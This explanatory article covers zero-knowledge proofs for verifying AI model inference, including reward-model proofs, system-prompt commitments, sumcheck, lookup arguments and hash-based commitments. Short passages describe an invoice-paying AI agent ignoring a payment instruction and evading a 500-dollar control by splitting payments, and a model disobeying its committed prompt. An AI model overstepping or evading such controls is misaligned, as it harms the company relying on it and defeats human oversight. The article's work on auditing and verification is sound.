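Many guardrails are themselves neural networks, so proving them unchanged takes far more computation. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs for *reward models*, which score a response to a request. Developers use the scores for training language models, moderation and audits. The prototype handles reward models of one, three and eight billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Producing a complete proof package took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking one took an auditor 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. The provable version agreed with the original model about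 which of two responses was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases.

The package specifies the request, the committed weights, the numerical settings and the version of the checking software. To test why this is necessary, Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of a model's computation and changed such details around it in six ways. The ordinary proof remained valid each time, but their own checks rejected every change. In moderation, these checks prevent a provider from changing the label on a harmless post's good score to present it as a harmful post's score.

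However, the prototype's proof begins after software has turned the text into numbers, so it doesn't establish that the numbers came from the post in question.

A few minutes per score is too slow for screening live chat but acceptable when somebody appeals a decision. Liao and colleagues recommend their system for delayed audits and settling payments. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework for adding zero-knowledge proofs to the routine deployment and maintenance of machine-learning systems. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, they also conclude that full proofs are best suited to audits on demand. Proofs for a small rule like the lender's don't need to wait for an appeal.

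### Rules in ordinary language

The instructions that govern a chatbot are mostly prose. Song's design ties each answer to the committed system prompt and tracks whether each part of the input came from the provider's templates, the user, or a tool's results. Only certain template sections can produce the special tokens that mark a conversation's structure, so a user can't type something that the model would process as the start of a new system prompt.

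Suppose the committed prompt tells the model never to recommend a dose of a medicine. A user asks about a headache, and the model recommends 400 milligrams of ibuprofen. The provider can still produce a valid proof for this answer, because the committed model did receive the committed prompt and did write the answer. If the provider later opened the commitment, the proof would be good evidence that the model had disobeyed. Song says the design does not protect against a model that cuts its own reasoning short under the committed prompt.

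The lender's rule is different because it is a calculation. A fixed series of steps turns the secret numbers and the applicant's data into "approve" or "refuse", and each step is an equation that a proof system can check. The instruction "treat applicants fairly" doesn't specify any such steps. Two careful people might disagree about whether the same refusal was fair, and a proof system has no equation to check until somebody decides what counts as fair.

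*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies claims that depend on such outside judgments. In one example, an AI system drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit for duty, which a physician has to judge. In another, AI designs a drug candidate whose properties a laboratory has to measure. The paper writes the claim as *D*^*f*(*x*) = 1, where *x* is the output, *D* is a public checking procedure, and *f* is the outside source that *D* queries. *D* is ordinary computation, but the answers from *f* come from a physician or a laboratory and cannot be computed from the model's weights.

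A provider can replace *f* with a second model that scores whether each answer follows the written rule. The provider can then commit to this model and prove that the answer scored above some threshold. The score may still be wrong, so the proof doesn't establish that the answer follows the rule. Liao and colleagues therefore do not claim that the reward models in their system are well trained, unbiased or aligned.

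The provider can instead rewrite part of the rule as code. For example, an AI agent that pays a company's invoices may misread or ignore the instruction "Don't make large payments without asking." The company can replace that instruction with a program, run between the agent and the bank, that rejects any transfer above 500 dollars unless a manager has signed it. For an unsigned transfer of 430 dollars, the proof is a range check showing that 500 − 430 is not negative, and it holds whatever the agent was trying to do. The bank could refuse any transfer without a valid proof, so the agent couldn't make a payment by bypassing the program. The code is cruder than the instruction it replaces, because an agent could avoid the limit by splitting a payment of 900 dollars into two of 450.

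This works because the program checks each payment as it happens, so nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour. Predicting it would be much harder, even for ordinary software. Kroll and co-authors point out that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. People can still prove such properties of particular programs, as the lender does by showing that *w*₄ = 0. A large language model responding to a prose instruction has no single weight that anyone could check this way.

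Developers sometimes use written principles in training to shape a model's behavior, and may not include them in the input when the model answers a question. If they don't, a proof about that answer covers the trained weights but not the principles. The developer could publish a commitment to the text, but connecting the text to the weights would require a further proof about the training. Even that proof would show only that the developer had used the text, not that the model had learned to follow it.

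## How is a neural network's computation turned into a proof?

The lender's rule consisted of a few sums and a comparison, and its proof could check each of them separately. A language model does the same kinds of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers and passes these lists through 64 layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of weights, called matrices, and applies a few other functions in between. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one of these matrix products takes 4,096 × 5,120 × 27,648 multiplications, or about 580 billion. Writing an equation for each multiplication would be impractical, so proof systems test the whole product at one random point instead.

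The provider first rewrites the network in whole numbers and expresses its operations as equations over a finite field. It commits to the weights once and to the intermediate values for each request. The verifier then tests the equations at random points. The last test reveals a changed weight by opening the weight commitment at a single point.

### Rewriting the network in whole numbers

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Each addition may round, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A finite field contains only whole numbers and has no rounding. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), a proof system for the small language model GPT-2, replaces each real number *x* with an integer *q* such that *x* = *S*(*q* − *z*). Here *S* is a scale and *z* is an offset, both usually shared across a whole layer. With *S* = 0.01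 and *z* = 0, the weight 0.37 becomes 37.

Multiplication changes the units. For example, a weight of 37 hundredths times an input of 15 tenths is 555 thousandths, which the network has to round to 56 hundredths before it continues. The rewritten network is called an *integer model* and is usually a little less accurate than the original.

Rounding is awkward in a finite field, because division there never leaves a fraction to round. The provider therefore works out the rounded result by ordinary means, and the proof only checks it. In Solberg's system Sable, most scales are powers of two. To show that *c* is *a*/2ᵏ rounded to the nearest whole number, the provider proves that

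0 ≤ *a* + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏ*c* < 2ᵏ.

For example, 1,003/16 is about 62.7, which rounds to 63. With *c* = 63, the middle expression is 1,003 + 8 − 1,008 = 3, which lies between 0 and 15. With 62 it would be 19 and with 64 it would be −13, so only the correct answer passes.

Qu and colleagues call a result supplied in this way *advice*. Using advice, they can prove a division or square root with a single range check, whereas one earlier method needed thousands of relations for divisions and exponentials.

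*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) uses the same trick for normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size, to keep them from growing too large. For the list (3, 4, 5, 8), the squares add up to 114, and dividing by 4 gives 28 with a remainder of 2. Wang's rule drops the remainder, adds 1, and accepts a whole number *r* as the root only if *r*² ≤ 29 < (*r* + 1)². Only 5 meets this condition, and checking it doesn't require computing a square root inside the proof.

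Choosing the next word also requires comparisons. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and, in the simplest setting, picks the token with the highest score. Sable proves this choice with a range check for each vocabulary entry, which shows that the entry's score is no higher than the chosen token's. Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary has 152,064 entries, so each generated token needs that many checks.

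The model writes one token at a time, but the provider has the complete answer before it starts the proof. It can therefore run the whole text through the model in one pass and prove all the tokens together. Earlier work on nanoGPT by South and colleagues needed a separate proof for each token.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the matrix *A* holds the numbers for two tokens, in rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the matrix *W* holds four secret weights, in rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of their product *C* combines a row of *A* with a column of *W*. The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full rows of *C* are (19, 22) and (43, 50). The proof uses arithmetic in the finite field of integers modulo the prime 97.

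To test all four entries together, number the rows and columns 0 and 1 and turn the table into a polynomial:

*C*(*x*, *y*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 22(1 − *x*)*y* + 43*x*(1 − *y*) + 50*xy*.

When *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, this polynomial gives the entries of the table. *x* and *y* can be any other numbers in the field too, and the result then depends on all four entries. Cryptographers call the polynomial the *multilinear extension* of the table. The verifier picks a random point, say (3, 5), and gets 152 − 220 − 516 + 750 = 166, which is 69 modulo 97.

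The provider has to show that 69 is the right value for *A* times *W*. *A* and *W* also have extensions. Setting *x* = 3 combines the two rows of *A* into one: −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8). Setting *y* = 5 combines the two columns of *W* into one: −4 × (5, 7) + 5 × (6, 8) = (10, 12). If the product is right, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must give the same value. It gives 166, which equals 69 modulo 97.

The verifier can't do this sum itself, because it doesn't know *W*. The *sumcheck protocol* solves this by reducing the sum to a single term. It goes like this:

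1. The provider joins the two terms into one polynomial. The blended row of *A* becomes 7 + *z*, which is 7 at *z* = 0 and 8 at *z* = 1, and the blended column of *W* becomes 10 + 2*z*. Their product is *g*(*z*) = (7 + *z*)(10 + 2*z*) = 70 + 24*z* + 2*z*², and the provider sends the numbers 70, 24 and 2.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, which matches the 69.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say *z* = 4, and computes *g*(4) = 198, which is 4 modulo 97.
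4. It knows *A*, so it can work out that 7 + *z* is 11 at this point. The other factor, which comes from *W*, must then be 18, because 11 × 18 = 198.

In the large product from Qwen2.5-32B, the sum has 5,120 terms instead of two. The provider pads it with zeros to 8,192 terms, and each round of sumcheck halves the number, so 13 rounds leave one term. Both Solberg and Qu et al. use Justin Thaler's version of this method, in which the prover's work grows with the number of entries in the two input matrices. These matrices have about 163 million entries, far fewer than the 580 billion multiplications in the product.

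Inside a real network, *A* and *C* are intermediate values that the verifier can't see. The provider therefore works backwards from the output, which the verifier knows. Each step turns a claim about the values leaving a layer into a claim about the values entering it, just as the claim that *C*(3, 5) is 69 became a claim about *A* and *W* at single points. Sanjaya and colleagues describe the general form of this procedure, the *GKR protocol*. At the end, the only remaining claims are about the input, which the verifier also knows, and the secret values the provider has committed to.

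### Where "the same weights as before" comes in

Every step before the number 18 would also work with the wrong weights. Suppose the provider has changed the 8 in *W* to a 9. The product now has the rows (19, 24) and (43, 54), and its value at (3, 5) is 206. The provider sends *g*(*z*) = (7 + *z*)(10 + 7*z*), which passes the first check because *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 70 + 136 = 206. At *z* = 4, however, the factor from *W* has to be 38. The commitment that the provider published last month opens to 18 there, and the provider can't make it open to 38.

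This works only if the verifier uses the published commitment and not a new one that arrives with the proof.

A *polynomial commitment* lets the provider prove the value of *W*'s extension at one chosen point, whereas an ordinary commitment can only be opened completely, which would reveal *W*. One method repeatedly folds the list of weights in half. For example, if the list is (5, 6, 7, 8), folding with *y* = 5 replaces each pair (*a*, *b*) with −4*a* + 5*b*, which gives (10, 12). Folding again with *z* = 4 gives −3 × 10 + 4 × 12 = 18. The provider commits to each shorter list, and the verifier spot-checks every fold.

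Spot checks on the plain lists would probably miss a single altered weight among millions. Sable therefore stores the weights in an error-correcting code that doubles the length of the list. Any two different lists differ in more than half of their coded positions, so a few random checks are very likely to detect a swap. Sable's verifier checks the code in 153 random places. Sable also divides large matrices into 1,024-by-1,024 blocks. The matrix in the Qwen product has 135 blocks, and the provider opens each one at the final point so the verifier can combine the values.

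Yunxiao Wang uses a different method in ZK-DeepSeek, an integer version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. For every matrix product, the proof must show that the input is the previous step's output, that the multiplication is correct, and that the weights match the published hashes. The weights are hashed inside the proof, as in South and colleagues' system. To check the multiplication, Wang packs each matrix into a polynomial in one random number. If that number is 2, the product from the example becomes 19 + 2 × 22 + 4 × 43 + 8 × 50 = 635. Packing *A* and *W* separately gives (1 + 4 × 3)(5 + 2 × 6) + (2 + 4 × 4)(7 + 2 × 8) = 221 + 414, which is also 635.

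Opening a commitment at a point reveals some information about the weights. The value 18 gives one equation in the four secret weights, and four such equations would usually be enough to solve for all of them. Systems that keep the weights secret mask these values with random numbers. Sable doesn't, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

### The chance of getting away with it

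The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* limits how often a random test can miss a false claim. Katz's *ZK Proofs* states that a nonzero polynomial of total degree at most *d* is zero at a random point of a field *F* with probability at most *d*/|*F*|, where |*F*| is the number of elements in *F*. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* therefore agree at a random point with at most the same probability, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial.

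Suppose the provider uses the right weights but reports the last entry of *C* as 51 instead of 50. The false table's polynomial differs from the true one by *xy*, which has degree 2, so the two agree at a random point with probability at most 2/97. At (3, 5) they differ by 15, so the provider has to prove that the value is 181, or 84 modulo 97, when the true value is 69 modulo 97.

The provider can't send the true *g*, because *g*(0) + *g*(1) is 69. It has to send a different polynomial of degree 2, which can match *g* at no more than two of the 97 possible values of *z*. If the verifier picks any other *z*, the opening of *W* reveals the cheating. Altogether, the provider's chance of cheating undetected is at most 4 in 97, or about 4%.

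For a sumcheck with *n* rounds and polynomials of degree *d*, the corresponding limit is *nd*/|*F*|. Real systems make |*F*| very large. Sable stores its values in a field of about two billion elements but draws the random numbers for these tests from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements built on it. For the 13-round sumcheck in the Qwen example, the limit is 26/2¹²⁴, or less than 2⁻¹¹⁹.

### Replacing the verifier's choices with a hash

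These limits hold only if the provider commits itself before it learns the random numbers. If it knew in advance that *z* would be 4, it could defend the false value of 84 by sending 89 + 3*z* instead of *g*. This polynomial gives 89 at 0 and 92 at 1, which add up to 181, or 84 modulo 97. At *z* = 4 it gives 101, or 4 modulo 97, the same value as the true *g*, so the opening of *W* would also match.

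The Fiat–Shamir transform prevents this by deriving *z* from a hash of the statement, the commitments, the earlier random numbers and *g*. If the provider replaces *g* with 89 + 3*z*, the hash changes, and *z* will almost certainly no longer be 4. The point (3, 5) would come from an earlier hash, taken after the provider had fixed *A*, *W* and *C*.

In the field of 97 elements, where a false claim passes up to 4% of the time, a provider that kept trying new false claims would probably need only a few dozen attempts to get a hash that let one pass. Solberg gives the general limit on a cheater's chance of success as *Qε*, where *Q* is the number of hashes the cheater computes and *ε* is the limit for any one round. For Sable, *ε* is 2⁻¹⁰³, which accounts for a small computing puzzle that adds computation to each attempt. Even after 2⁶⁴ hashes, a cheater's chance would be at most 2⁻³⁹, or about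 one in 550 billion. An honest prover must also do a lot of hashing, since a Sable proof uses about a million random values.

### Lookup tables for softmax and activation functions

Matrix products need only addition and multiplication, but a language model also uses functions that can't be computed with these operations alone. In the *attention* part of each layer, the model combines information from earlier tokens into each token. It computes a score for each earlier token, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

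No short polynomial computes an exponential exactly. The provider and the verifier therefore agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that each pair of values it used is a row in the table. A very small table might list 16*e*⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers, where *x* is how far a score lies below the highest score:

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16*e*⁻ˣ, rounded | 16 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

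Suppose three tokens score 9, 8 and 8. These scores are 0, 1 and 1 below the highest, so the table gives 16, 6 and 6, which are 57%, 21% and 21% of the total. The provider has to prove that (0, 16), (1, 6) and (1, 6) are all in the table, without revealing which rows it used.

A proof of this kind is a *lookup argument*. A widely used one is LogUp, which Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, introduced. It starts by merging each pair into one number with the help of a random multiplier. If the multiplier is 10, the pair (*x*, *y*) becomes *x* + 10*y*, and the four rows of the table become 63, 61, 22 and 13 modulo 97. The provider then shows that two sums of fractions are equal:

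1/(*Z* − 63) + 1/(*Z* − 61) + 1/(*Z* − 61) = 1/(*Z* − 63) + 2/(*Z* − 61) + 0/(*Z* − 22) + 0/(*Z* − 13).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each row of the table, and the number on top counts how often the provider used that row. In general, if the lookups are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and *m*(*v*) is the count for the table entry *v*, the equation is

Σ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*).

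If some *a*ᵢ is not in the table, its fraction has no counterpart on the right. The verifier tests the equation at a random *Z*. With *Z* = 70, the denominators are 7 and 9. Modulo 97, 1/7 is 14 and 1/9 is 54, so both sides come to 14 + 54 + 54 = 122, or 25. Suppose the provider wrongly used (1, 7) for one of the tokens. This pair becomes 71 and its fraction is 1/(−1), or 96, so the left side is 67 instead of 25.

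A provider that knew *Z* could choose counts that made the right side 67 too, so it must commit to the counts before the hash gives it *Z*. Solberg adds that the number of lookups in one test must stay below the prime, because 97 copies of the same wrong fraction would add to zero modulo 97. Sable splits its lookups into batches for this reason.

The provider adds the fractions in pairs, using *a*/*b* + *c*/*d* = (*ad* + *bc*)/*bd*. This takes only additions and multiplications, so sumcheck can prove each round of pairing.

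Sable's table also prevents the provider from understating the highest score. The table starts at 0, so if the provider claims a maximum that is too low, some token's *x* is negative and has no row. A second lookup shows that the maximum is one of the tokens' scores, so the provider can't overstate it either.

The same method handles *activation functions*, the simple curves that a network applies to each number between matrix products. Without them, successive matrix products would amount to a single one. Sable has a table of 32,769 inputs for SiLU, a common activation function. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries for each function.

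Range checks can also be done by lookup. The lender proved that a number was small by writing it in 13 binary digits, but it could have looked the number up in a list from 0 to 8,191. Sable puts its range checks and its fixed functions in one table of about 67 million rows. Qu and colleagues need ranges that may exceed four billion numbers, too many to list. They use a lookup argument called Lasso, which splits each number into smaller pieces and looks up every piece in a much shorter table.

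### Why long texts are expensive

Most of the computation in a language model grows in proportion to the length of the text, but attention grows with the square of the length, because each token needs a score for itself and every token before it. A text of *S* tokens has *S*(*S* + 1)/2 such scores. That is about 8.4 million for 4,096 tokens and about 134 million, or 16 times as many, for 16,384 tokens.

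Qwen2.5-32B repeats this in each of its 64 layers with 40 separate sets of scores, called attention heads. That is about 21 billion scores for the shorter text and 344 billion for the longer one. In Solberg's system, each score requires a lookup, and the whole proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so attention accounts for roughly half of them.

Sumcheck can't avoid this work, because each score goes through the exponential table and the provider has to commit to every result. The provider doesn't have to commit to the scores one by one, since they are entries of a matrix product. Solberg notes that some current models limit most of their layers to a sliding window of recent tokens, which would remove most of the table lookups.

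### Proving one layer at a time

For the 16,384-token text, the provider commits to about 600 billion intermediate values, which take up about 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. To limit memory use, Sable goes through the model one layer at a time. It makes two passes and recomputes values when it needs them again, so it never holds more than one layer's values and still produces a single proof. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve also loads the weights into the GPU in layer-sized segments.

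Other designs split the proof itself into pieces. The provider must then show that each piece's output is the next piece's input. Otherwise, it could prove that layer 1 turned the user's question into one set of numbers and that layer 2 produced the answer from a different set.

Zhaohui Wang's NanoZK links the pieces with a chain of hashes. The provider makes a commitment *B*ₗ to the numbers that leave layer *l*, and then computes

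*c*ₗ = *H*(*c*ₗ₋₁, *B*ₗ, *l*),

where *H* is the hash function SHA-256. The proof for layer *l* shows that the layer turns the numbers behind one link of the chain into the numbers behind the next. The verifier checks each proof and makes sure that each one starts from the link where the previous one ended. The provider computes the hashes outside the proofs, because putting a single SHA-256 computation inside one would add about 25,000 equations.

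Each layer's proof must also show that its weights belong to the Merkle tree whose top hash the provider has published for the whole model, because the chain alone doesn't prove which model the layers came from. Without this check, a provider could run the first 11 layers of an approved model and substitute a twelfth that needs less compute.

Splitting the proof by layer barely weakens it. The whole proof can be false only if at least one layer's proof is false or somebody has broken a commitment, so the total chance of error is at most the sum of these small chances. Wang puts that total at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers. However, the largest complete layers Wang proved were 128 numbers wide, and the proving times for GPT-2, which is 768 wide, are projections.

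To save time, an auditor could check only some of the layers. Wang suggests starting with those whose weights affect the output most. In GPT-2, the half chosen this way accounts for 64.7% of the model's total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. But a provider that knows which layers the auditor will skip can change them freely, and Wang says full soundness requires checking every layer.

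zkComposer, by Sanjaya and colleagues, splits proofs in order to make them faster. They found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads on a machine with 192 cores, because the extra threads were mostly waiting for memory. zkComposer divides the model into groups of consecutive layers. The provider first runs through the model and commits to the numbers at each boundary between groups. After that, the groups no longer depend on one another, and different cores can prove them at the same time.

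Neighbouring proofs share the commitment at their boundary. A commitment fits only one set of numbers, so the output of one group must be the input of the next, and the link needs no extra proof. But using a commitment in two proofs means opening it more often, and each opening could reveal a little about the hidden numbers. Sanjaya and colleagues therefore mask each commitment with enough random values to cover all its openings. The provider can count the openings in advance because the model's architecture is public.

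With 12 groups, zkComposer proved GPT-2 up to 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT on the same machine, and up to 6.84 times as fast when it also divided the text into sections. A provider short of memory can instead prove the groups one after another, which cut peak memory use by a factor of up to 8.1.

The verifier now has several proofs to check instead of one. In NanoZK this is a small burden, because the proofs for a 12-layer model take up only about 83 kilobytes in total. Yunxiao Wang instead merges the proofs. Checking a proof is a computation, so the provider can prove that it checked two proofs and found both valid, then send this new proof in their place. It repeats this pair by pair until one proof covers the whole model. The size of that proof doesn't depend on the number of layers.

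## How do zkSNARKs and zkSTARKs differ for this task?

A proof system for a neural network has two parts. One turns the computation into equations and tests them at random points. The other commits the provider to its weights and intermediate values, so it can't change them between tests. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe these as largely independent choices, since the same sumcheck prover can work with very different commitments. The commitment has the larger effect on the verifier because it mostly determines the proof's size, whether somebody had to carry out a secret setup beforehand, and whether a quantum computer could forge a proof.

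People usually use "SNARK" for proofs whose commitments are based on elliptic curves and "STARK" for proofs whose commitments are based on hash functions. The definitions overlap, though, because a zkSTARK that consists of a single short message is also a zkSNARK. Infobae reports that Anthropic calls FlashProve a zkSNARK. According to Solberg, its main parts are Merkle trees, Reed–Solomon codes and proximity tests, which are typical of a STARK.

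### Elliptic curves and the secret setup

In cryptography, an *elliptic curve* is a finite set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Anyone can multiply a point *G* by a number, which means adding that many copies of *G*. Recovering a secret number from *G* and the result is the *discrete logarithm problem*, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to solve it when the number is very large.

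The best-known commitment of this kind is KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Somebody first picks a secret number *τ* and publishes the points *G*, *τG*, *τ*²*G* and so on. To commit to the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8, the provider treats them as the polynomial *f*(*X*) = 5 + 6*X* + 7*X*² + 8*X*³ and adds up 5 copies of *G*, 6 of *τG*, 7 of *τ*²*G* and 8 of *τ*³*G*. The sum, *f*(*τ*)*G*, is the commitment, and the provider can compute it without knowing *τ*. A commitment to a million weights would also be a single point.

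Later, the verifier asks for *f*(2), which is 109. If 109 is correct, *f*(*X*) − 109 is divisible by *X* − 2, and the quotient is *q*(*X*) = 8*X*² + 23*X* + 52. The provider sends *q*(*τ*)*G*, and the verifier checks that

*f*(*τ*) − 109 = (*τ* − 2) × *q*(*τ*).

It does this with a *pairing*, an operation that multiplies two numbers hidden in curve points and compares the result with another hidden number. If *τ* is 3, both sides of the equation equal 193. If the provider claims any value other than 109, the division leaves a remainder, so no polynomial *q* satisfies the equation.

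A provider that knew *τ* could forge a proof without a polynomial. To claim that *f*(2) is 100, it could send 202*G*, because 302 − 100 = (3 − 2) × 202. It could then use any weights today and forge a proof that they were the ones it committed to last month.

For this reason, a group of people creates *τ* together in a *powers-of-tau ceremony*. Each participant multiplies the hidden number by their own secret and then deletes the secret. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) explains that nobody can recover *τ* as long as at least one participant was honest. A provider can take part, but its customers should check that it wasn't the only participant.

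Yunxiao Wang notes that Groth16, an older zkSNARK, requires a separate setup for every circuit, so a provider would have to repeat the setup whenever it changed the model's architecture. PLONK needs only one setup for all circuits up to a certain size.

Elliptic-curve proofs can also work without a secret setup. Zhaohui Wang's NanoZK uses the *inner product argument*, whose points anyone can generate from public data. Its security depends only on the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem, but the verifier's work grows with the amount of committed data. Yunxiao Wang's ZK-DeepSeek also needs no secret setup. It uses a pair of curves that have no efficient pairings, so it couldn't use KZG, which requires them.

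A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem with Shor's algorithm. It could then work out *τ* from the published points and make the inner product argument accept false values. A proof reliably dated to before such a machine existed would still be good evidence. But a reference commitment that has to last for decades would be unsafe, because the provider could eventually open it to different weights. The hidden numbers may stay secret even then. NanoZK's commitments are *perfectly hiding*, meaning every possible list of numbers fits the published point equally well, so no amount of computing power can reveal which list was used.

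### From circuits to building blocks

The ZKML compiler and EZKL were among the first general tools for proving machine-learning models. Both translate a model into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system that can use KZG. This works for many kinds of model, but general-purpose systems aren't designed for huge matrix products. Chen and colleagues estimate that proving one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, could take hundreds of hours this way. Systems designed for one kind of network are faster but harder to reuse. For example, zkCNN was designed for image-recognition networks and zkLLM for language models, and neither can prove the other's kind of network.

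ZKTorch is an attempt to get both advantages. Chen and colleagues found only 61 operations in the models of a standard benchmark suite, the edge category of MLPerf. They wrote a set of small protocols, called basic blocks, that can be combined to prove all 61. A compiler rearranges a model's layers so that proving them takes less computation, then breaks them down into basic blocks. The provider makes a KZG commitment to every table of numbers that passes from one block to the next, which ties each block's output to the next block's input.

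For activation functions, ZKTorch uses a lookup argument called cq, whose proving time doesn't depend on the size of the table. This helps because the tables are often much longer than the list of values the provider has to look up.

### Sumcheck provers for neural networks

zkCNN, zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve are built around sumcheck. zkCNN introduced a version for *convolutions*, in which a network slides a small table of weights across an image. zkLLM added lookups and a special protocol for attention, and proved language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

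Sumcheck suits neural networks because the prover's work is almost proportional to the size of the data. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes passes over 8,192, then 4,096, then 2,048 terms and so on, for a total of fewer than 16,384. Many circuit systems use a transform that takes about *n* × log₂ *n* steps for *n* values, which is about 28 steps per value for a list of 268 million values.

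*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses sumcheck and lookups to prove complete answers from GPT-2 and Google's small model Gemma 3. It only certifies that the finished text is correct, much as Sable does. This avoids writing the whole procedure for generating text as a circuit, which would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to imitate a computer's memory. Both would take a lot of computation. DeepProve can also divide the work among several machines, so each needs less memory.

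A sumcheck ends with a claim about the committed data at one point, so these systems still need a commitment. zkLLM uses one based on pairings, and its proofs are smaller than 200 kilobytes. Sable combines sumcheck with a hash-based commitment, and its proofs are 106 to 477 mebibytes (a mebibyte, or MiB, is slightly more than a megabyte). Most of this difference in size comes from the commitment, although Sable's proofs also cover larger models and longer texts.

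### Merkle trees and the proximity test

Hash-based systems replace the curve points with a Merkle tree. *SoK: Hash-Based Polynomial Commitments and Low-Degree Tests* (Skatharoudis, 2026) lists their advantages: they need no secret setup, they rely only on a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and they are plausibly safe against quantum computers. The best known quantum attacks on hash functions are far less effective than Shor's algorithm is against curves, and a longer hash compensates for them. Safety is only plausible because nobody has proved that no better attack exists.

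zkSTARKs can use much smaller numbers. A curve-based system needs a field about 256 bits wide to keep the discrete logarithm problem hard, even when a weight has only eight bits. Sable's field elements fit into 31 bits, which processors handle far more quickly.

The provider again uses *f*(*X*) = 5 + 6*X* + 7*X*² + 8*X*³ to commit to the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8. It calculates *f* at eight points, twice as many as there are weights, and puts the results into a Merkle tree. The list of results is a codeword of a *Reed–Solomon code*. Two different polynomials of degree three or less can agree at no more than three points, so changing one weight changes at least five of the eight entries.

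The top hash fixes the eight entries, but they may not form a codeword, because the provider could have hashed any eight numbers. The verifier therefore runs a *proximity test* to check that the list is at least close to a codeword. The most widely used test is FRI, which Eli Ben-Sasson and co-authors published in 2018.

The test folds the list in half again and again. The eight points come in pairs, *x* and −*x*. Separating the even and odd powers of *X* gives *f*(*X*) = (5 + 7*X*²) + *X*(6 + 8*X*²). If the random number is 5, the provider combines the two brackets as

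−4(5 + 7*Y*) + 5(6 + 8*Y*) = 10 + 12*Y*,

where *Y* stands for *X*². These are the same numbers, 10 and 12, that the folding method in the matrix example produced. The provider calculates the new polynomial at four points and puts the results into a second, smaller tree.

The verifier now spot-checks the fold by requesting the entries at 1 and −1, which are 26 and −2. Half their sum is 12 and half their difference is 14, which are the values of the two brackets at *Y* = 1. The folded list should therefore contain −4 × 12 + 5 × 14 = 22 at that point, and it does, because 10 + 12 × 1 = 22. The folding continues until only a constant is left.

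A list with one wrong entry would probably pass. This is harmless because the list is still much closer to one codeword than to any other, and the rest of the proof treats the provider as committed to that codeword. The test has to catch lists far from every codeword.

BaseFold, which Sable uses, runs these folds alongside a sumcheck. The final constant is then the value of the weights' extension at the point the sumcheck produces.

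Each spot check needs the hashes that connect the opened entry to the top of its tree. A tree of about 16.8 million entries requires 24 hashes per check, each 32 bytes long. Without any optimization, Sable's 153 checks would need about 118 kilobytes of hashes for one such tree, and a proof for a large model involves many trees. By comparison, each of NanoZK's curve commitments is about 64 bytes.

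The checks also reveal entries of the encoded list, which is a problem when the provider uses the same weight commitment for years. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal enough entries to reconstruct every weight. A provider can prevent this by mixing random numbers into the list before encoding it, but the protection lasts for only a limited number of openings, so a provider using FlashProve has to renew its commitment after about 16 million requests. Song avoids the limit by opening the weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees the entries.

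Zero knowledge is thus an extra feature of a hash-based system. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool that adds it to proof systems of Sable's general type with only about 3% more work by the prover. VEIL's developers used Claude to write its main theorems in the proof checker Lean.

### The proximity conjectures

The proximity test works only if a bad list stays bad when the provider folds it. Each fold mixes two halves of the list, *f* and *g*, using a random number *z*, and an unlucky *z* might turn two bad halves into something close to a codeword. A *proximity gap* theorem limits how often this can happen. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) states roughly that if enough of the combinations *f* + *z* × *g* are close to the code, then *f* and *g* are both close to it.

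The number of spot checks depends on what fraction of a list's entries can be wrong before the theorem stops applying. Let *ρ* be the number of weights divided by the length of the encoded list, so *ρ* is 1/2 in Sable. A long-standing proof covers lists in which up to about 1 − √*ρ* of the entries are wrong, which is 29% here. A single check then misses a bad list up to about 71% of the time, so it takes 160 checks to reduce a cheater's chance of escaping detection to 2⁻⁸⁰.

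Many designers went further and assumed that the theorem holds almost up to 1 − *ρ*, or 50%, a limit called *capacity*. Each check would then miss only half the time, and 80 checks would be enough. The assumption halves the number of checks for any *ρ*, because √*ρ* × √*ρ* = *ρ*. It was tempting because it makes the proofs considerably smaller.

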